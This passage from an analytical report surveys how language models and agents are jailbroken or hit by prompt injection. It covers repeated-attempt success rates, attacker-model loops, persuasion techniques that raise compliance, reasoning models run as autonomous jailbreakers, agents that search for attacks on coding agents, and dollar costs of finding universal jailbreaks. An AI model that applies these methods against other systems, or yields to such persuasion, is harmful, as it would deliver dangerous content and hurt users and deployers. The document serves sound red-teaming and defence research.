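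Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli thinks this may only reflect the finite size of benchmarks, because once a single hardest request remains, the average has to follow that request's exponential. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted the results at 10,000. He tested it only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model. An outsider cannot do this to a closed model.

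Because *p* varies between requests, repeated failure suggests that a request has a low *p*. In the invented set, the first 100 tries break 67% of the requests, but another 100 break only 21% of the rest, because those are mostly hard. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer does better to switch requests after repeated failure, while one who needs a particular answer may face a *p* far below the average.

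Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, observed this decline in a small test. He sent 60 unaltered HarmBench requests, up to ten times each, to three small open models. Phi-3 Mini gave a harmful answer to 52% of the requests within ten tries, Llama 3.2 3B to 10% and Qwen3 4B to 7%. For Phi-3 Mini, the published figures imply a success rate of about 11% per try over the first five tries and 3% over the next five. Topol interprets the early successes as a period in which the model's safeguards weaken. But if each try was a new conversation, as seems to be the case in his protocol, earlier tries cannot have weakened the safeguards. A mixture of easy and hard requests would produce the same decline.

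### A small budget makes hard requests look safe

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much effort each request takes when the attacker never gives up. The attack is white-box and builds on the suffix searches described above. In each round, the program samples answers from the target model, picks a harmful and relevant one, and adjusts the suffix for up to ten steps to make that answer, rather than a fixed opening, more likely. If the search stalls, it samples more answers or lengthens the suffix. Each round builds on the last, so the rounds are not independent tries, but effort is just as uneven across requests.

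The researchers attacked 40 open models with 100 requests each and no limit on rounds. Every request eventually succeeded on every model, in fewer than 14 rounds on average. The hardest request took 6 rounds on Llama-3.1-8B and 926 on MiMo-7B-RL. On most models the mean was far above the median because a few requests took most of the rounds. For MiMo-7B-RL the median was 2 rounds and the mean 16.9, and the 926-round request accounted for more than half of that model's total. For Mistral-7B the median was 1, and a single request took about 70% of the rounds.

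Model size is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to break. Among eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the mean number of rounds needed ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 55 for Gemma-7B. Training seems to matter more. MiMo-7B-RL, a version of MiMo-7B-Base with added reinforcement learning, took three times as many rounds on average as the base model.

If the researchers had stopped after 30 rounds, the limit they gave the rival attacks, 30 of the 40 models would have had at least one request that looked safe. On GPT-OSS-20B, where the median was 31 rounds, about half the requests would have looked safe. A tester who stops early learns only that the attack needs more rounds than the limit. Likewise, if 100 plain repetitions of a request all fail, *p* may still be as high as 3%, since 100 tries at that *p* all fail about 5% of the time.

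Giving attacks different numbers of tries also distorts comparisons between them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran a follow-up that allowed two attacks five answers per request each, because the original settings allowed one a single answer and the other up to 25.

The 100% success rate may be inflated, because an attack with no limit on rounds has unlimited chances to produce an answer that the judge wrongly counts as a success. Xiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers on five qualities and counted a total of 0.6 or more as a success. Harmfulness contributes at most 0.4, so a completely harmless answer with full marks for relevance, usefulness, coherence and not refusing would pass. The answers they profiled did score high on harmfulness, and their spot checks agreed with the scores, but some of the quickest or slowest successes may be false positives.

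### Prompt injection by number of attempts

For AI agents, the number of attempts matters at least as much, but most developers have not published results showing its effect. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that only Anthropic's included success rates by number of attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier version of a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had had the same 4.7% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. Large differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain the shortfall at 100 attempts.

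Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives much lower success rates on a newer version of the benchmark: 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15, where the series ends. The rates for the older Claude Fable 5 were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no defences aimed specifically at prompt injection, but general safety classifiers were on and diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model.

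These rates may make the model look more robust than it is, because the attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1. Competitors wrote them to target other models, and Gray Swan selected the ones that transferred well. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an attacker program that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the tests. The next table gives the results for Fable 5.1, without and then with injection defences. In the coding and computer-use tests, the defences were probes that inspect what the agent reads for signs of an injection. The browser test used attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and its defences also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

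| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, undefended | Scenarios broken, undefended | Successful attempts, defended | Scenarios broken, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

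Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters but saved only two of the 40 scenarios. A defence that lowers *p* makes each success take more attempts, but 200 are usually still enough.

All of the stronger coding attacker's successes in undefended tests came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A cybersecurity classifier had diverted about 64% of requests to it from Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, which may have contained the more dangerous attacks. An attacker can also still succeed if only the weaker model fails.

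Attack success rates in computer use have fallen a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, and 57.1% by the 200th with them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, although the two tests may have used different attacker programs.

### When repetition is free

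Repeating an attack takes almost no effort for someone who has a model's weights, or who can test prompt injections on a private copy of the agent and send the victim's agent only the one that worked best. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims instead of repeating them against one. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, each summarised by an AI agent. If *p* is 0.1%, the attacker can expect one success per thousand inboxes and may not care whose it is. The same rate is therefore less reassuring to the provider than to an individual user.

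A rate limit slows attacks that need many tries. At 100 tries a day, a request with a success probability *p* of 1% per try takes a day on average to succeed, and one with *p* of 0.01% takes more than three months. The delay protects secrets that soon lose their value, but an attacker with many accounts can make more tries a day.

Bans add a cost that grows with the number of failures. If each failed try has a chance *q* of costing the attacker the account, and a new account costs *A*, the expected spending on accounts is

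*A* × (1 + *q* × (1 − *p*) / *p*)

Suppose that accounts cost $10 each and one failed try in a hundred leads to a ban. An attacker with *p* of 1% then needs about two accounts, which cost $20, and one with *p* of 0.01% needs about 101, which cost $1,010. At a cent per try, the queries cost $1 and $100, so in both cases the accounts cost at least ten times as much as the queries. Bans add little to the attacker's costs if accounts are nearly free or the provider rarely notices failures.

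Some failures end the attack for good, for example when the victim disconnects the agent or warns everyone else who might be attacked. If a failed try ends the attack with chance *d*, the attacker's overall chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, this is about 9%, and more money does not raise it unless the attacker can improve *p* or find another target. If the first failure is always final, the chance is just *p*. Attacks on people are often closer to this case, since a person who has seen through one message remembers it when the next arrives.

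## AI models that persuade other AI models

People who jailbreak chatbots by hand read each refusal and rework the request to get around it. They need fewer queries than a program that resends the request with random changes and makes no use of the refusals, but their time is expensive. Since 2023, attackers have been able to give this work to a second language model, called the attacker model.

### The attack loop

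*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method, PAIR. An attacker model starts with general instructions and one harmful request, and writes a message meant to make the target model comply with the request. The target answers, and a judge scores whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives its message, the answer and the score, and tries again. The loop needs no access to either model's weights, so anyone who can query two chatbots can run it. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR found jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on gradient search. PAIR's messages are normal prose, so filters that look for meaningless strings don't catch them.

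Three later methods vary this design. In TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions at each step and continues from the most promising ones. Crescendo moves from harmless questions towards the harmful one within a single conversation. In PAP, the attacker model gets no feedback and restates the request using a persuasion technique.

Running an attack loop for many steps adds surprisingly few successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which attacks on three Claude models first succeeded. With TAP, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and new successes had dropped sharply by the third. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was PAP, which takes only one step. We would expect this pattern if some requests are much easier than others, as in the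 tests of repeated attempts.

### Persuasion principles from psychology

PAP draws on research on people. The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted ways of getting people to comply into seven principles. People comply more readily with authorities, people they like, members of their own group (unity) and those who have done them a favour (reciprocity). They also comply to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment), because others are doing the same (social proof), or because an opportunity is about to pass (scarcity).

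Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025). They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. For each principle, they wrote a version of the request that used it and a similar control version that did not. In the authority version of the insult request, for example, the user claimed that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control version, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. They ran each version 1,000 times, or 28,000 conversations in total. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a principle. According to Security Boulevard's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult request and from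 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug request.

The researchers now call that study preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) is a larger study of three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows compliance rates for the insult in the first study and for drug synthesis in the second.

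| Principle | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Compliance also differed greatly between the control versions. For the insult request, it was 2% with one control wording and 90% with another, so incidental wording can matter as much as any principle. Meincke and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the principles, because each principle's effect depends on how the prompt applies it.

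They attribute the smaller effect in 2026 partly to the newer models and partly to how easy the insult request had been. The second explanation doesn't fit well, because in 2025 persuasion raised compliance about as much for the drug request (38 percentage points) as for the insult (39). The choice of models probably matters more. The reasoning models sometimes noticed the technique, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up.

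Persuasion reduced search cost modestly in the 2026 study. If every try had the average chance of success, persuasion would cut the average number of tries needed from 2.8 to 1.9. The researchers had deliberately chosen substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The reduction would matter most for requests that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, which the study did not test.

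Nobody knows for certain why these principles work on models. Meincke and colleagues think models learn them from human text, which is full of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and from human raters who reward polite and cooperative answers. But models don't respond to persuasion exactly as people do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a technique in which someone makes a large request, accepts the refusal and then asks for something smaller. This works on people, but strategies based on it are among the weakest against models. The opposite technique, starting with a harmless request and escalating, had average attack success rates of 84% to 94% in earlier studies. A model that has learned from human text might be expected to respond to both techniques.

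### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used a much simpler set-up than earlier attacks. An attacker model received one set of instructions and one harmful request, then talked to the target for ten turns without supervision. The four attackers, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which can plan in text that the target never sees. Each attacker tried 70 requests on each of nine targets, making 2,520 conversations on subjects such as cybercrime, drugs and weapons. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if it got a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

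When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave top-scoring answers to only 4.3% of them. With the attacker models, the reported success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer from any of the nine targets in any of the ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to succeed.

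The attackers' success rates varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and argued against the harmful request.

The targets differed even more. The next table gives the published results for seven of them, with all four attackers combined. The last column shows the 280 conversations with each target divided by the number of requests broken.

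| Target model | Requests broken, of 70 | Conversations per broken request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 (90%) | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71%) | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 (71%) | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43 (61%) | 6.5 |
| o4-mini | 24 (34%) | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 (33%) | 12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 (2.86%) | 140 |

Hagendorff and colleagues write that reasoning models "collapse the traditional cost curve of red-teaming" (attacking a system to test it). They argue that an attacker no longer needs a team of skilled people or an elaborate gradient search, only one capable reasoning model. This is mostly right about labour, because the model's instructions have to be written only once. Writing them did take some human skill. The researchers refined the instructions through extensive pretesting, and the attacking models mainly used the techniques listed there. Flattery or rapport-building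 appeared in 85% of the models' messages and an educational pretext in 69%.

The claim is much weaker for the cost of breaking a particular target. If a conversation costs ten cents, breaking a request costs an average of 44 cents on DeepSeek-V3 and $14 on Claude 4 Sonnet. Even $14 is not much, but the attacker can't choose which request will break. On Claude 4 Sonnet, four attackers with ten turns each failed to break 68 of the 70 requests, so the experiment puts no upper limit on the cost of breaking those.

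The pooled figure of 97% is about right for an attacker who just wants the information, because they can get it from the weakest model available. An attacker who wants to turn a particular company's assistant against the company has to break the model it uses, so the figure for that individual model is the relevant one.

In one of two experiments added to the journal version, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested ten of the requests with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker. Only 4 of 900 answers got the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning is essential for high success rates. However, 4 in 900 is a share of answers, while DeepSeek-R1's 90% is the share of requests with at least one success in 90 answers. Counted by answers, the reasoning attackers' success rate ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. DeepSeek-V3 also got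 a higher average harm score (0.885) than Qwen3 235B (0.55), which is a reasoning model. Reasoning probably helps, but the comparison doesn't show that it is essential.

In the other experiment, the researchers tested a defence by appending a fixed instruction to every message the target received. The instruction was to refuse if earlier messages had asked for or escalated towards something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking, only 5 of 900 answers got the top score. The instruction adds almost no computation, but it might make the model less helpful, which the researchers left for future work. They also didn't revise the attacker's instructions to get around the defence.

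### The capability gap

Four attackers are too few to show whether better models generally make better attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Their 22 attackers were open models, which they fine-tuned not to refuse to take part. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 tries each, and recorded the attack success rate of the best method for each pair. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

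An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's score rose to about 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and rapidly above that.

A model's success as an attacker correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, than with its scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. They note that the evidence is only a correlation, and that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly. Capable models also do better on almost every part of the exam, which makes it hard to isolate any one skill.

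Using a better judge inside PAIR, by contrast, hardly changed the attacker's success rate within 25 tries. Stronger judges were better at identifying which message had worked best, but an attacker can do that after the search, and so does not need to pay for an expensive judge during it.

To predict success, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*))

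The fraction *x* / (1 − *x*) is the odds of a correct answer. A rise from 90% to 95% therefore counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, since each roughly doubles the odds. For an attacker with a score of 0.62 and a target with 0.80, the gap is

log(0.62 / 0.38) − log(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90

The negative sign means that the target is more capable. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line,

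logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The median line over the targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With a gap of −0.90, the right side comes to −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9%. For an attacker and a target with equal scores, it is 31%. The next table gives the rates that the median line predicts for other pairs.

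| Attacker's score | Target 0.62 | Target 0.80 | Target 0.898 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.898 | 89% | 64% | 31% | 11% |

These are success rates within 25 tries, and an attacker who made more tries could do better. The line also depends on the attack method. A stronger method such as TAP still works when the target is further ahead of the attacker, so a better future method would raise the predicted success rates.

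### A forecast for human attackers

The bottom row of the table shows the forecast for human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human expert would score 0.898 and stay there while models improved. Human attackers would then succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 0.80, but only 11% against one that scores 0.95.

Some recent evidence supports this. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that prompt injections written by people in a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the writers had aimed their attacks at other models, as in Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1.

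The forecast has several weak points. It uses an exam score as a stand-in for skill at jailbreaking, for people as well as models. People who find a trick that works on one request will reuse it on others and share it, which the four automated attacks did not do, and they can also use an attacker model themselves. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score change the forecast a lot. If a target improved from 0.95 to 0.99, or four more correct answers in a hundred, the forecast for humans would fall from 11% to less than 1%.

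The score does not account for the target's safety training. Four early Llama models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were far harder to break than their scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the median line. They suggest that Llama 2 was robust because it refused too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

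Capability also leaves much of the difference between target models unexplained in Hagendorff and colleagues' results. Llama 3.1 70B is older and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, yet the same attackers succeeded on 33% of requests against it and 90% against DeepSeek-V3. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have likewise found that more capable models are not reliably harder to break. The trend in Panfilov and colleagues' data may partly reflect developers working harder on the safety of their best models. If so, a developer who skips that work will not get the protection the curve predicts.

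### Paying once for an attack program

PAIR and similar methods start from scratch for every request and every target. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) instead let an AI agent improve the program that writes the attacks, much as the agents in *Claudini* improved suffix searches. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edited the attack program, a fixed test ran it against the targets for five minutes, and three judge models scored the answers. The agent kept the edit if the score rose and undid it otherwise.

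In the last 13 of 30 rounds of tests against GPT-4.1, an agent that could change only the program's numerical settings averaged a 46% attack success rate per attempt. An agent that could also add new prompt templates averaged 64%, and one that could rewrite the whole program averaged 79%.

The researchers did two main runs. The first, against four older models, cost $41.07 and found 579 jailbreaks, or about 7 cents each. The second, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, cost $74.78 and found 258, or about 29 cents each. On these harder targets, the starting techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time, and nearly all the successes came from two techniques the agent added later. Both runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours. The judges accounted for more than half the spending in each run. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could use a cheaper judge, which would reduce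 the cost.

The researchers kept 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them, unchanged, to other models. The table shows the share that worked on the five models the agent had not attacked in either run.

| New target | Prompts from the first run | Prompts from the second run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21% | 44.5% |
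| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 8.5% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The best existing collection of jailbreak prompts averaged 23.0% on the same models. The prompts from the harder run transferred more evenly, but neither set did well on GPT-5.2.

Gautam and colleagues say that an attacker pays the $116 discovery cost once and can then spread it over any number of new targets, each of which costs another $1 to $3. In the profit condition, *F* is $116 and *v* is about a cent per prompt. On GPT-5.2, 17 of the 200 prompts from the second run worked, so each success cost 6 to 18 cents, excluding the discovery cost.

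This is very cheap, but the attacker only gets answers to the requests in those 17 prompts. An attacker with a different request would have to run the attack program again, and the transfer test didn't measure how well that would work on a new target. Single prompts are also unreliable, as they were in Best-of-N jailbreaking. When the researchers sent the prompts from the second run again, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates stayed stable.

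### Research agents against production agents

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) applied the same approach to agents that can edit files and run commands. It targeted Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both ran on models from three Chinese companies (MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), so the results do not measure the robustness of Claude or GPT models.

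The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Before each attack, an agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what result would prove it wrong. It kept an explanation only after confirming it several times. The search produced 117 reusable explanations rather than reusable prompts or programs. Many of the weaknesses involved authority and context. In the most common type, a target accepted a claim of authorisation without checking it. In the next most common, the attacker split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

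In the final test, the agents had one attempt at each new task and no feedback. They succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the best of five rival methods. Success varied by benchmark, from 20–25% for injections into an agent's everyday tasks to 75–77% for multi-step requests typed by the user. Without the rule about stating what would refute an explanation, success fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

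The method's lead over earlier attacks is smaller than it first appears. Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks published with each benchmark, which need no search. These succeeded 37.0% of the time, averaged the same way, which was more often than any of the five rival methods. The rivals also used a different attacker model, Qwen 3.7 Max. When the researchers ran their own method with that model against DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, success on the multi-step requests fell from 86% to 70%, equal to the best rival. Success on the other two benchmarks fell by 4 and 6 points. Part of the advantage therefore came from a more capable attacker model, as the capability gap would suggest.

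The search took few queries. Attacks on Claude Code needed 594 in total, an average of 66 for each combination of benchmark and model, and attacks on Codex needed 634 in total. Each query was a full attack with a ten-minute limit, so running them one after another would take at most about 11 hours for an average Claude Code combination and at most about 17 hours for combinations that needed 100 queries.

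Explanations found on one model and then used on another succeeded, on average, 88% as often as those found on the second model itself. The results varied widely between models. Explanations found on DeepSeek V4 Pro worked better on MiniMax M2.7 than those found on MiniMax M2.7 itself, while explanations found on MiniMax M2.7 succeeded only 43% of the time on Kimi K2.6, compared with 71% for those found on Kimi K2.6 itself.

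Defenders can use the same explanations. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each type of weakness, such as a check for authorisation before any privileged action. Together, the patches reduced the attack success rate on multi-step requests from 76% to 35%, a larger reduction than any general-purpose filter they tried. They tested the patches by replaying the old attacks, so the 35% doesn't account for new attacks an attacker might find by searching again.

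### Which attackers gain and which lose

On the median curve, the attack success rate depends only on how much the attacker improves relative to the target. When both score 0.62, the rate is 31%. It falls to 9% if only the target improves to 0.80, rises to 68% if only the attacker does, and stays at 31% if both do.

Attackers whose abilities stay the same lose out, including people who write jailbreaks without help from a model and anyone who relies on a stored collection of old prompts. AutoRISE's first set of prompts already worked only 3% of the time on GPT-5.2.

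Attackers with little skill of their own and a target that doesn't change gain the most from new attacker models. They can switch to each new model as it comes out, while the target may be a downloaded model that nobody will update or a company's product that still runs on last year's version. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

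The best evidence on attackers that keep pace with the newest targets comes from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had a swarm of agents search for prompt injections and share notes, with four versions of Gemini and several leading open models as targets. All the targets, including models that had done well in public injection tests, were much less resistant to more capable attacker models. The attacks were easier than real ones because the goal was an unrelated tool call that did no direct harm, so the target's knowledge of what is dangerous offered little protection, and because Gemini ran without its external defences. The open models were easy to attack despite their high scores on capability tests, so a strong attacker model is not necessarily hard to attack.

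An attacker also needs a capable model that will cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes broke off its own attack on ethical grounds once the target had started to give harmful answers, and Panfilov and colleagues had to remove the safety training from their attacker models, which requires access to the weights. If closed models reliably refused to attack, outsiders would be limited to open ones, and the relevant gap would be between the best open model and the target. But Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in AutoRISE, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cooperated with Mao and colleagues, in both cases as part of safety research, which a criminal could also claim to be doing.

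## The price of a jailbreak for four commercial models in July 2026

Most attacks described so far aim at one harmful answer. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak across a whole domain, so the price of finding one is closer to what Schechter meant by cost to break. In its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated that price for four flagship models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceX's AI division, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

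### From 67 techniques to 1,500 candidates

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as part of a story. The others make the request more persuasive, disguise its wording or press for more detail afterwards. Companies tend to patch their models against widely shared prompts, so the researchers rewrote most of the techniques instead of copying them.

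These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 based on what usually works. The researchers did not adjust any combination in response to the target's answers.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. Three automated evaluators judged each answer. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist for that request.

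Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used a three-stage filter for each model and domain. A candidate first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Those that passed the last stage counted as universal jailbreaks. In each domain, a candidate that failed the first stage used 8 attempts, and one that reached the last stage used 104.

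Without a jailbreak, the models nearly always refused. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain wording. Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each complied with one request, and Grok complied with 15.

The simplest price is the money spent on model usage divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals include every candidate that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as the price of an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, because neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

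### The dollar formula

The researchers also calculated a second price, meant to estimate what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would spend. This attacker takes candidates from the list in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that reaches 75%. The expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *D*

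Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the prompt and answer and on the company's prices. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate, since every candidate gets 8 attempts and the share *s* that passes this screen gets another 95. *V* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *V* / *W* is the number of candidates the attacker tries before succeeding. *D* corrects for near-duplicates.

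The figure of 103 tests comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many tests, an attacker has an 80% chance of accepting a template that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. Telling 80% from 75% with the same confidence would take 441 tests, and the price would rise roughly in proportion. A large part of the price therefore goes to confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and an attacker who accepts less certainty pays less.

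The correction *D* depends on how many techniques the working jailbreaks have in common. The overlap *r* between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every candidate uses. If *W* jailbreaks all work equally well and every pair has the same overlap, the correction simplifies to

*D* = 1 + (*W* − 1) × *r*

In an example with invented round numbers, an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 20 of 1,000 pass both tests, and the overlap is 10%. An average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost 35 cents. The attacker tries 50 candidates, at a cost of $17.50. *D* is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the final price is about $51. If the attacker skips the screen and runs all 103 tests on every candidate, each candidate costs $2.06 and the final price rises to about $299.

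The table gives the published results of this formula, with the price for an attacker who skips the screen in brackets.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 ($719) | over $14,200 | $136 ($838) | $164 ($925) | $206 ($954) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 ($3,300) | over $14,200 | $393 ($2,800) | $316 ($1,900) | $581 ($6,200) |
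| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening candidates with trial requests makes the search 5 to 7 times cheaper on Grok and 6 to 11 times cheaper on Gemini. A single trial request per candidate is enough to cut Grok's median price over the five domains from $925 to $129. With 30 trial requests, the price rises to $323 because the attacker spends too much on candidates that don't work.

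Grok and Gemini withstood the random search only in biology. Both companies block most plain biology requests before they reach the model (81% to 83% for Grok and at least 97% for Gemini), while Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other domains. These filters probably help, but a filter that blocks plain requests may not block disguised ones. Grok's filter also stopped 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemical was the domain where Grok was cheapest to jailbreak.

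### Which of the two prices to believe

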